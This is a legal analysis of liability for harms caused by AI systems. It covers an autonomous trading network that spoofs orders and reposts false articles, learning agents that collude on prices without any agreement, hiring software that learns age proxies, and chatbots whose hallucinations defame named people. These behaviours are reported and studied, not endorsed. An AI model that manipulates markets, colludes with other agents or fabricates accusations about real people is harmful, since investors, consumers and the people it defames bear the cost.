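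The withdrawn orders are a harder case. Courts have described market manipulation as "intentional or willful" conduct, and some have required proof that an ordinary-looking trade had no legitimate economic reason. If the network traded futures, the ban on spoofing would also apply. Byrd quotes guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the futures regulator, that reckless trading "will not constitute a 'spoofing' violation".

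The analysis so far covers only the day the designer switched the network on, but he kept running it and could see what it did. Bathaee concedes in a footnote that someone who watches a system constantly place and cancel orders may suspect spoofing, and may be wilfully blind if he then neither monitors nor limits it. Under the Supreme Court's test, a wilfully blind defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Telling the compliance department not to analyse the logs would probably count as a deliberate step, but merely leaving them unread may not.

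Suppose the compliance department reports on 3 March that the network cancels nearly all its large orders and has reposted three false articles. The report makes it no easier to hold the designer responsible for trades before that date. If he changes nothing and the network reposts a fourth false article on 10 March, he is at least reckless about that repost.

He is also now practically certain that the network will cancel its next large order, and tort law would treat that certainty as intent. The commodities laws may demand more. In *Braman v. The CME Group* (2015), a federal court in Illinois held that knowing one's actions might affect futures prices is not enough for a private manipulation claim. A reply to the report such as "I see how it works now, leave it running" would hurt the designer most, because he would then have adopted the network's plan as his own, and his position would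 be close to Coscia's.

### Collusion without an agreement

Antitrust lawyers face a similar problem in proving an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Two petrol stations generally don't break it if they watch each other's signs and both keep prices high without any understanding between them. Economists call this tacit collusion. If the stations' software learns to do the same, there may be no agreement and nobody who wanted one.

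*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a financial market in which a few traders know what an asset is worth. Heavy trading moves the price and reveals what they know, so they earn most as a group if they all hold back, though each has an incentive to trade more. When learning programs took the place of these traders, they held back and made higher profits than they would have under competition, "without agreement, communication, or intent".

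That phrase annoyed Brown (2025), who asked in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* how there could be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. Newer experiments give the dispute some substance beyond the choice of words. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, start from the idea that a cartel lasts only if its members punish cheats. They copy a running market, force one trader in the copy to cheat for a single period, and check whether its rival reacts differently from the rival in the original.

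In this test, the trading programs moved 86% of the way from competitive trading to a full cartel, but they did not enforce it. When one program cheated, its rival did not react, and the cheating was profitable. Random noise during training had made aggressive orders look unprofitable, so the programs stopped trying them too early. Dou and colleagues had already identified this bias, along with real punishment strategies that appear when there is little noise. When Tran and Yu reduced the noise, they did find a reaction, but it was too weak to make cheating unprofitable.

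Programs that set prices behave more like a real cartel. Calvano and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple learning programs in a simulated market could keep prices high and punish a seller who undercut. When Tran and Yu repeated the experiment, the rival responded to a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the program that cut first lost money. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) found that bidding programs in simulated electricity markets also learned to keep profits above the competitive level, especially where the network's capacity was tight. The paper describes its results as a warning rather than as conclusive.

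A customer who overpays because two sellers' pricing programs punish each other's discounts is as badly off as the victim of an ordinary cartel. But if each seller trained its program separately, it's hard to identify an agreement between the sellers.

The best-known American case about pricing software could be argued without answering that question, because people were involved throughout. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that it used confidential data from competing landlords to align their rents. The software had features that limited rent cuts, and RealPage held meetings where competitors shared sensitive information, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. A lawyer can look for evidence of an agreement in data-sharing contracts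 and meeting minutes without asking what an algorithm learned.

RealPage settled in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement the following May (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). RealPage must stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents and stop training its models on data from active leases (MLex, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, 2026). LivCor, one of the landlords in the suit, accepted a final judgment by the start of July, and WSOC-TV reported that a separate case by North Carolina was still active.

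The settlement therefore controls what goes into the software, and the court never had to rule on whether the landlords had agreed to anything. Announcing the settlement, the head of the department's antitrust division said that competing companies "must make independent pricing decisions". Two landlords with separately trained programs would be making independent decisions, but their tenants might still pay rents as high as a cartel would charge.

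### Bathaee's sliding scale

Bathaee's remedy is to make the required mental state depend on how transparent the system is and how closely people supervise it.

| | Transparent system | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| **People supervise it** | The ordinary tests of intent and causation apply | Relying on a system one doesn't understand can be evidence of intent |
| **It acts largely alone** | Negligent design, testing or monitoring is enough | The designer or user bears the risk, even of harm that nobody foresaw |

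He would adjust each test to match. For effect and gatekeeping intent, a plaintiff could rely on negligence if the system acted alone. For basis intent, someone who used an opaque system would have to justify its decisions, so the bank would have to defend its valuations. The test for causation would be whether the harm was a foreseeable result of letting a black box act alone, even if no one could have foreseen that particular harm.

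The trading network belongs in the bottom right-hand corner of Bathaee's scale, because people can't approve orders that come and go in milliseconds and the designer doesn't understand the strategy. For autonomous systems in highly interconnected markets, Bathaee wants a rule that he admits is "functionally equivalent" to strict liability (liability regardless of fault). Yet he rejects strict liability as a general rule, because a designer can't take precautions against harm he can't foresee and because the risk would deter small firms. He can say that he confines it to dangerous settings, but he is still applying the rule he rejects to the case he began with.

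A bill introduced in the Senate in 2023 took a middle course. It would have made anyone who deployed an AI model liable for everything the model did, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Gensler described this as essentially strict liability, but the exception makes it look more like negligence with the burden of proof reversed. Bathaee's designer did nothing to stop false reposts, so he could not have met that burden.

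Either approach could get the investors their money back, but would be a poor basis for sending the designer to prison, since a criminal penalty for fraud is hard to justify when the person was merely careless. Bathaee's proposal to relax intent tests should distinguish between compensation and criminal punishment, but it doesn't.

The other axis of the scale, transparency, has changed since 2018. Bathaee defined a strong black box as one that experts can't analyse even by reverse engineering its outputs. Tran and Yu learned a good deal about their systems by experimenting on copies. They trained a small language model to set prices, in one case against a rival that copied its last price and in another against a rival that kept undercutting it. Each resulting model, paired with a copy of itself, charged about twice its costs and earned around one and a half times the competitive profit. Their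 prices alone could not have distinguished the two pairs. But when they forced a 10% price cut, the first pair ignored it and the second matched it in full, which made the cut unprofitable. The second result was fragile and appeared in only four of nine training runs.

An expert could test the trading network in much the same way. She could run one copy with its Twitter account and one without, or feed it true and false articles, and compare the trades. She would need a saved copy of the network and a realistic replica of the market, and the replica may be difficult to build. Reading what a system writes about its plans, if it writes anything, would be easier but can mislead. Some of the models that Tran and Yu tested wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated.

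Even a perfect experiment would establish only what the network was doing. If it showed that the reposts served to move prices, a designer who never knew this would have no more intent than before, but he would find it harder to show that he had taken reasonable care. Byrd found spoofing by running his trader in a simulated market with a detector attached, and a firm could do the same before trading with real money. As such tests become easier, a firm that skipped them will also have more trouble showing that it took reasonable care.

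## Mobley v. Workday: discriminatory motive in hiring software

US employment law gives a rejected job applicant two ways to sue for discrimination. In a disparate treatment claim, the applicant must prove the employer's motive, namely that it turned him down because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. In a disparate impact claim, he can argue without proving motive that a neutral-looking practice shuts out one group more than others without a good enough reason. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company required a high-school diploma for jobs that people without one were already doing well. Congress later wrote these claims into Title VII, the main federal statute on race and sex discrimination at work.

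An employer can defend a practice under Title VII by showing that the job requires it, though the applicant still wins if the employer refused an equally good alternative that did less harm. In an age discrimination claim, the employer needs to show only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. An applicant who proves a discriminatory effect but not a discriminatory motive can't get punitive damages under Title VII.

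The usual test of motive comes from *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave military veterans absolute preference for civil service jobs, and about 98% of its veterans were men. Helen Feeney got the second-highest score in one exam but was ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. The legislators knew that the rule would hurt women. The Supreme Court still upheld it, because discriminatory motive requires that legislators chose the rule at least partly "because of" that harm, not merely "in spite of" it.

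This is narrower than intent in tort. Under *Feeney*, the man who sweeps leaves into a drain, practically certain that it will flood, intends the flood only if it is part of his reason for sweeping.

### The same facts, two results

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and years of experience in IT support and customer service. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and that all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job much like the one he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in northern California, set out these allegations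 in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

Her later *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes two of the tools. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job posting and the application, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Mobley alleges that the second tool, the Workday Assessment Connector, detects when an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommends fewer of them. He also alleges that its algorithms learn only from the employer's current staff. Workday's lawyers told the court that the connector only links employers to other firms' products.

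Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024, partly because it left unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" was discriminatory, as Law and the Workplace (2024) reported. A disparate impact claim must allege a significant disparity, a specific practice and a causal link between them, and Lin found that Mobley's second complaint plausibly alleged all three. The hundred-odd jobs he had applied for were with employers in different industries that had little in common except Workday, and rejection e-mails sent in the middle of the night suggested that no human had made the decision.

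At this stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true, but a hundred rejections are weaker evidence of discrimination than they sound. According to the plaintiffs' figures, which Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, employers using Workday's recruiting software received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every thirteen applications. If every application had that average chance, roughly one in 2,700 people who applied a hundred times would be rejected every time. With so many applicants, this would happen to plenty of people even without discrimination.

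The disparate treatment claim failed on the same facts. Lin accepted that the software could plausibly infer Mobley's race and age from his attendance at Morehouse and his graduation year, 1995. But Mobley also had to allege facts suggesting that Workday intended the tools to discriminate, and he argued only that Workday was aware of their effects. Under the appeals court's precedents, an employer that is "merely aware of the adverse consequences" of a policy has not discriminated intentionally. Lin left Mobley free to bring the claim again if he found evidence of a motive in Workday's documents.

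### How a software vendor became an employer

Workday also argued that it was not an employer. The federal statutes apply to employers, but they define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers have handed over to it something they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. Workday is the legal agent here, and its software is what it allegedly uses to do the job. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's vendor is not its agent, because the vendor takes no part in choosing applicants.

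At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that sells a tool it knows screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers who buy it. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. On Workday's reading of the statutes, neither would be liable, because the vendor was not an employer and the employers did not know what the tool did. On Lin's reading, the vendor would be liable for its own motive.

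Treating the vendor as an agent helps the applicant prove intentional discrimination only if somebody had a discriminatory motive. If the vendor had trained its tool on past hiring decisions and never noticed how it treated applicants from historically Black colleges, the applicant would gain a second defendant who had no such motive.

### How a model learns age without seeing it

Suppose an insurer has records of 1,000 past applicants, half of them under forty, and both halves were equally good at the job. Its managers preferred younger people, and hired 150 of the 500 younger applicants (30%) and 50 of the 500 older ones (10%). The insurer deletes ages, birth dates and graduation years, then trains a model to predict from a CV whether the managers would hire the person.

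Some CVs mention Lotus Notes, an office e-mail program popular in the 1990s. The managers never cared about it, but 80% of older applicants list it, compared with 10% of younger ones.

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | Hired overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CV mentions Lotus Notes** | 15 hired of 50 | 40 hired of 400 | 55 of 450 (12%) |
| **CV doesn't mention it** | 135 hired of 450 | 10 hired of 100 | 145 of 550 (26%) |

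When ages are removed from the data, the model learns that applicants who mention Lotus Notes were less than half as likely to be hired as others, and it gives them lower scores. Mentioning Lotus Notes is a learned proxy, a feature that stands in for age because the two tend to occur together.

Now 1,000 similar people apply, and the model recommends the 550 who don't mention Lotus Notes. That is 90% of the younger applicants and 20% of the older ones. The managers used to hire older people at a third of the rate for younger people, and the model recommends older people at less than a quarter of the rate for younger people. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978 for race and sex, a ratio below four-fifths is a warning sign. If the managers then hire from the recommended applicants at their old rates, they hire 135 younger people and 10 older ones, compared with the 150 and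 50 they would have hired before.

Humans make every final decision in this example, but the software still keeps 40 older people from getting jobs. So Workday's point that its customers decide whom to reject is relevant to who shares the blame, but it doesn't show that a tool had no effect.

Deleting "Lotus Notes" might not help much, because a real model has hundreds of other features to use, such as career length or the name of a long-defunct employer. The model's accuracy would not be a good defence for the insurer either, because the model accurately predicts whom the managers liked, not who sells insurance well.

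Nobody has shown that Workday's products work like this. A tool that compares a CV with a job posting needn't learn from past hires. Workday told HR Dive (2026) that its tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics", but the insurer could truthfully say the same of its model.

### Who had a motive?

The insurer's managers had a discriminatory motive, but they acted on it years ago against different people. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held an employer liable where a biased supervisor set out to get an employee fired and someone without that bias did the firing. Unlike that supervisor, who meant to harm the person who sued, the insurer's managers had no such plan for applicants they had never heard of.

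The person who chose the data probably used past hires because those were the records the company had. That was careless if the managers' habits were well known, but carelessness isn't a motive. An e-mail showing that someone picked the records from one branch because "everyone there is under thirty" would be evidence of a discriminatory motive.

The choice of target, meaning what the model learns to predict, is more revealing because there are usually alternatives. The insurer could have predicted sales or customer complaints instead of the managers' approval. But even a suspicious target may be lawful. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), a company fired a 62-year-old a few weeks before his pension rights vested. The Supreme Court held that years of service are distinct from age, even though the two tend to rise together, so an employer that acts on years of service is not necessarily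 acting on age. Lin cited this case against Mobley. The Court left room for a claim against an employer that uses such a feature because it assumes that the people who have it are old. When a model learns a proxy such as Lotus Notes, nobody has made that assumption.

Then an audit shows the insurer the gap between 90% and 20%. If it keeps using the model because replacing it is expensive, it knows what will happen to older applicants but still acts only "in spite of" it. A securities lawyer would call the designer of a trading network at least reckless for doing the same. That isn't enough for disparate treatment, although a jury may start to doubt the insurer's explanation if it kept refusing a cheap fix. If the insurer responded to the audit with "good, we wanted digital natives anyway", that would supply the motive.

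Correcting the gap can also be risky. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact claim. A company that changes a racially skewed model's scores after seeing them therefore creates a record of its motive, whereas it may have no provable motive if it leaves the model alone. Retraining the model before anyone relies on it is safer. The insurer faces less risk because the federal age statute allows employers to favour older workers over younger ones.

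Claimants may never see the audit. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She did order Workday to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce. These are relevant to whether it knew of any disparities, because it uses the same tools as its customers. Knowledge alone would not revive Mobley's intent claim, but evidence of it might help his lawyers find out someone's reasons for acting.

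### Britain: direct discrimination without a bad motive

British law has a similar pair of claims, direct and indirect discrimination, but a good motive is no defence to direct discrimination. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free. Women then reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so Mr James, who was 61, had to pay and his wife did not. The council only wanted to help pensioners. The House of Lords held by three to two that the council had discriminated directly, because Mr James would have swum free if he had been a woman.

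Under this approach, courts do not have to look for hostility, but they would not necessarily find that the insurer's model discriminates directly. Listing Lotus Notes is only loosely related to age, whereas pension age depended entirely on sex. The model gives a thirty-year-old who lists Lotus Notes the same low score as a sixty-year-old who does. When a criterion is not discriminatory in itself, British courts ask why the decision-maker acted, including any unconscious reasons. It is unclear how they would do that for a trained model. An older applicant would have a stronger claim of indirect discrimination, where the insurer would have to justify the model's effect.

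### The Texas act

Texas, by contrast, requires intent. Its Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. A disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to show that intent (quoted in DCI Consulting's *Texas Passes AI Governance Law*). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so individuals cannot sue under it. The neighbouring section on constitutional rights is narrower, applying only where infringing those rights was the developer's or deployer's "sole intent" (Texas Legislature, *Business and Commerce Code*).

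An earlier bill would have made employers assess their systems for bias, but the legislature dropped that duty, as Mondaq notes. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips called the replacement a "soft-touch" approach. One reasonable argument for it is that a small company can control what it asks a model to do far more easily than it can predict every statistical difference in the results. Opponents of disparate impact liability also argue that it pushes employers to count applicants by race and adjust the numbers, which may itself be unlawful under *Ricci*.

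On the other side, Fisher Phillips pointed out that Texas law already banned intentional discrimination, so the new ban adds little. It also doesn't cover the insurer, since nobody there intended anything about the people the model turned away. A company that is liable for effects has a reason to look for them, but under an intent test it gains little by looking and may create a document that could be used against it. The stated purposes of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* include protecting people from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks". That is the language of negligence, and it fits poorly with a ban that a company can't breach through negligence.

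The words "by itself" still allow the attorney general to use a disparity alongside other evidence of intent. He can demand documents from a company, and a large disparity together with an audit and a refusal to act might persuade a court. But the act refers to discrimination that is already unlawful under state or federal law, so courts will probably read "intent" as *Feeney* does.

Texas employers are still subject to Title VII, so a Black applicant there can sue under federal law over a model's effects. Colorado chose a different standard for its AI law, which would require employers that use high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" against discrimination. In March 2026, HR Dive described the law as due to take effect that June.

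### What the federal retreat leaves to claimants

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, to stop using disparate impact in enforcement. The EEOC had earlier supported Mobley in court and cited its own guidance on hiring algorithms, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

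A president can't repeal a statute by executive order, so private claimants keep their disparate impact claims, and states can enforce their own laws. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) observes that the EEOC had never brought an AI case of its own, so the immediate loss is also smaller than it looks. But an agency can investigate before it sues, while private claimants have to get their evidence from the defendant. In the Workday case, the magistrate judge denied the claimants both the bias tests and the customers' applicant data, the latter because Workday had no legal right to demand it from its customers.

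Age claims are the most vulnerable to a requirement to prove intent. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate impact claims under the age statute. Under those rulings, an older applicant in Chicago or Atlanta has no federal age claim if a learned proxy screens him out and nobody intended that. Lin disagreed with the two courts on 6 March 2026, partly because she found the EEOC's longstanding interpretation persuasive, and HR Dive reported that she rejected Workday's argument based on Congress's failed attempts to amend the law. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal her ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

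State law has since become more useful to the plaintiffs. In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination statute even for people who live and apply for jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday is liable under that statute for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable for theirs. Lin also let one plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, argue that the software treats gaps in employment as a proxy for illness.

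No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate against anyone. Lin's 2025 order let people aged forty and over join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked her to certify classes for their other claims. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked her to break up the age group, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. It argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the group's members, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contains no ages.

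Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the nearly 500 employers that had not switched on a disputed feature as from the 112 that had. If so, this is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, because it suggests that they would have failed without the software. But the comparison is crude, because a tool can substantially lower an applicant's chances even when rejection is the usual result with or without it. A proper test would compare success rates by age with the feature on and off, which requires the employers' data and some way of estimating ages. Lin has suggested using graduation years to estimate ages when working out whom to notify about the case. The hearing on both motions is on 9 March 2027.

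## Defamation suits over statements that no person wrote

Motive matters much less in defamation cases, where the main question is what the publisher knew. Defamation is the publication of a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. In the United States the plaintiff also has to prove fault. A private person generally has to prove only negligence, but a public figure has to prove "actual malice", which the Supreme Court defined in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) as knowing that the statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was.

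Actual malice means publishing a statement while knowing it is false or with reckless disregard for whether it is true. It does not depend on spite, so a newspaper that loathes a senator but believes its story about her does not act with actual malice. Reckless disregard requires that the publisher actually had serious doubts about the statement's truth. The plaintiff must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, which is a higher standard than the balance of probabilities.

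A private plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover for actual harm. But under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), at least on matters of public concern, he must prove actual malice to get punitive damages or damages that the court presumes.

### Whose state of mind counts

A reporter who invents a quotation knows that it is false, and her newspaper is liable for it. Language models also invent quotations, which the industry calls hallucinations, but there may be nobody who knows that such a statement exists until a user reads it. *Can AI Defame?*, a guide to these cases by the law firm Crowell, suggests that defendants can therefore argue that hallucinations never meet the actual malice requirement, because no human chose them.

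The law professor Eugene Volokh writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) that the relevant knowledge is the company's, not the AI's. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware ruling, Adams (2026) stated the rule more narrowly, saying that the plaintiff must eventually show that the particular people in the organisation who were responsible for the publication had the required state of mind.

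This rule seems to prevent plaintiffs from combining what different employees knew, which the jury in the Bank of New England case was allowed to do. Suppose a customer service employee knows that a chatbot's statement is false, but the engineers who run the chatbot do not. The plaintiff has to show which of them was responsible for publishing the statement, which is unclear when nobody approves each answer.

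### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. The summary falsely described it as a suit against Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, for fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, found neither negligence nor actual malice, the ABA Journal reported. She granted summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial because the evidence left nothing for a jury to resolve.

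Her first ground was that the statement was not defamatory. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that she held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as "actual facts", partly because ChatGPT had warned him about errors. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, Riehl testified that he did not believe the answer at first, and he confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false. This ground may not help OpenAI much in other cases, since few people who read something alarming about a stranger will check it as Riehl did.

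The second ground was fault. Walters offered no testimony, documents or expert report to show that OpenAI had been negligent. Cason also rejected the idea that a developer is liable simply because its model hallucinates, which would have turned negligence into strict liability. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that her reference to industry standards invites expensive arguments about what the industry is and whether a company should have adopted newer methods that work better. A plaintiff who can afford an expert could use those arguments to try to prove negligence.

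Walters was also a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) quotes the test as whether OpenAI knew the statements were false or "was aware of the likelihood" that it was circulating false information. Walters argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it could hallucinate. Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular output would probably be false. She also credited OpenAI for its warnings and its work to reduce hallucinations. Her third ground was that Walters could not recover damages.

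A developer's general knowledge that its chatbot makes errors does not establish actual malice, which concerns the particular statement. If one in fifty of a chatbot's summaries contains a false accusation, the developer is practically certain that the chatbot will defame somebody this week, but it still has good reason to think that any given summary is accurate. Newspapers are in a similar position, since they know that they will have to print corrections next month.

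Her reliance on OpenAI's precautions is less convincing. A company can spend heavily on accuracy and still know that its chatbot is telling people something false about one man. Steps against hallucination therefore don't always rule out actual malice, although Goldman reads the ruling as implying that they do.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says he warned Google long before its AI tools generated the statements he is suing over. In December 2023 he found that Bard, Google's first chatbot, was linking him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution if asked. He posted about it on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. He posted again in February 2024. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried and failed to help him and had resigned. By then Google had merged Bard into its newer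 system, Gemini.

On 31 July and 12 August 2025, Starbuck sent letters that reached Google's legal department. The 22 statements in his lawsuit date from 14 August to 17 October that year. They include accusations of sexual assault, a criminal record and a shooting. Starbuck says Google's tools invented all of these accusations and sources for them, and Google has not argued that any of the accusations are true. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* reports that a Google spokesperson said most of the allegations concerned Bard hallucinations that Google had dealt with in 2023, and added that a creative user can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading. The claim about 2023 is hard to reconcile with the 2025 dates of the 22 statements.

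On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage, Delaware courts ask only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. Adams had not been shown the letters, but she held it possible that they listed the same false statements, that they reached the people responsible for policing the output, and that those people could have acted and did nothing. She also did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had accepted that it can for the purposes of its motion.

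Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams distinguished it. Cason had ruled in that case after both sides gathered evidence, including unrebutted expert testimony on OpenAI's warnings. Adams had no evidence of what warnings Google displayed or who saw them. Walters also had no evidence that OpenAI could have known of the falsehood, whereas Starbuck alleges that he told Google in advance.

One of her supporting points is doubtful. She noted that Google's AI allegedly fabricates sources, and that courts accept fabrication as evidence of actual malice. They accept it because a human writer who makes up a source knows it is fake. When a model makes one up, there may be no person who knew it was fake, so the fabrication is not evidence of what anyone at Google knew.

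### The chatbot's "confession"

Starbuck also relies on Gemini's answers to his questions about Google. One described a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people Google's executives disagree with politically. Another gave 2,843,917 as the number of users who had received false statements about him.

Adams let both allegations stand. She thought it possible that the system had examined its own design, found that Google built it to defame people like Starbuck, and reported this accurately. She called the theory "sensational" but left it for the parties to test once they had evidence. Volokh had earlier called the supposed admissions "red herrings" and said they are not evidence of the facts.

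Volokh has the stronger argument. In the law of evidence, an admission is a statement by a party to the case or by someone who can speak for it, such as an employee discussing her own work. Gemini is neither a party nor someone who can speak for one. A court could instead treat the answer like a breathalyser reading, which is useful only if someone shows that the device produces accurate results. Starbuck would then have to explain how the answer could reflect the executives' motives.

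Gemini could have produced the words without any plot, because language models learn from public text, which contains many accusations that Google is politically biased, perhaps including Starbuck's own posts. A model would not learn what executives said in a private meeting unless a record of the meeting was in its training data or its instructions. Models' explanations of their own behaviour are also often unreliable, so even if Google had engineered a bias, Gemini might well have been unable to report it.

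An expert could test the confession by asking Gemini the same question about a hundred other people, including left-wing politicians and people who don't exist. The confession is evidence of an engineered bias only if Gemini is more likely to produce it when someone engineered a bias than when no one did. If Gemini would "confess" in 60% of such conversations either way, the confession should not affect a juror's view.

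The figure of 2,843,917 users has the same weakness, although Google's records might confirm or refute it. Google objected that Starbuck wants the court to believe a system that he says constantly invents things about him. Adams answered that the system need not always be wrong. That is true, but it doesn't help a jury that can't tell which of the system's statements are right.

The complaint quotes one of Gemini's answers as describing "a specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about Starbuck. If an engineer at Google read that answer, she had a reason to check the system's other answers about him, even if the model had no insight into itself. The answer would then be evidence of what she had read, whether or not it was accurate.

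### Wolf River: negligence and lost contracts

Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Minnesota, probably doesn't have to prove actual malice to win damages for its losses. In September 2024, its employees found that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries above its search results, falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. According to the complaint attached to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), Google cited four web pages for the claim, none of which supported it. One was the attorney general's announcement of a suit, which listed ten parties but not Wolf River. Google's search box also suggested the search "Wolf River Electric lawsuit".

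The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) calls Wolf River's case considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because the company appears to be a private plaintiff with evidence of real losses. One customer read the claims, heard from Wolf River's chief executive that they were false, and still cancelled a $150,000 contract. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

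The cancelled contract is also good evidence against a defence based on the first ground in *Walters*, because at least one reader took the Overview as fact and acted on it, whatever warning Google displayed.

Wolf River may also have the evidence of negligence that Walters lacked. Two of the four cited pages, the announcement and a local news article about it, never mention the company. An expert could testify that a simple automatic check for the company's name on those pages might have caught the error. Google could reply that such checks would also remove many accurate summaries, and a jury could weigh these arguments without knowing what Google's employees thought. But Wolf River has also claimed presumed damages, which do not require proof of financial harm, and it may have to prove actual malice to recover them.

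No court had addressed these questions by January 2026, when a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts. Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court.

### What Google knows after a complaint

A public figure must prove actual malice, so it isn't enough to show that the company carelessly failed to check a statement. A prior complaint to the company can help prove actual malice. James Keene is an author and former FBI operative whose story Apple TV dramatised in *Black Bird*. He alleges that in May 2025 a Google AI Overview described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He complained twice that month and again after 27 June. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his claim that Google privately apologised and blamed an unknown error by its AI. On 15 June 2026, another Overview allegedly described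 him as serving life without parole.

The 2025 Overview is poor evidence of what Google knew, because it could have appeared without anyone at Google seeing it. The 2026 Overview is much better evidence if Keene's account is right, because Google had already apologised for the same falsehood. Volokh made a similar point about Starbuck, saying that it might be enough for actual malice if Google kept publishing the statements after its executives and lawyers knew they were false. A federal judge in Illinois let part of Keene's case proceed in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October.

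Some of the later statements are new. In July 2026 an Overview allegedly called Keene a "successful drug/gun dealer", and in September another called him a former drug kingpin. Google could not have learned from complaints about a life sentence that these descriptions were false. At most it could have learned that its system was unreliable about Keene. That may still be enough to show recklessness, which courts can find when a publisher had obvious reasons to doubt its source. An editor who knows that an informant told several lies about a man looks reckless if she prints the informant's next story about that man without checking it. Starbuck may need this argument too, depending on which statements his letters listed.

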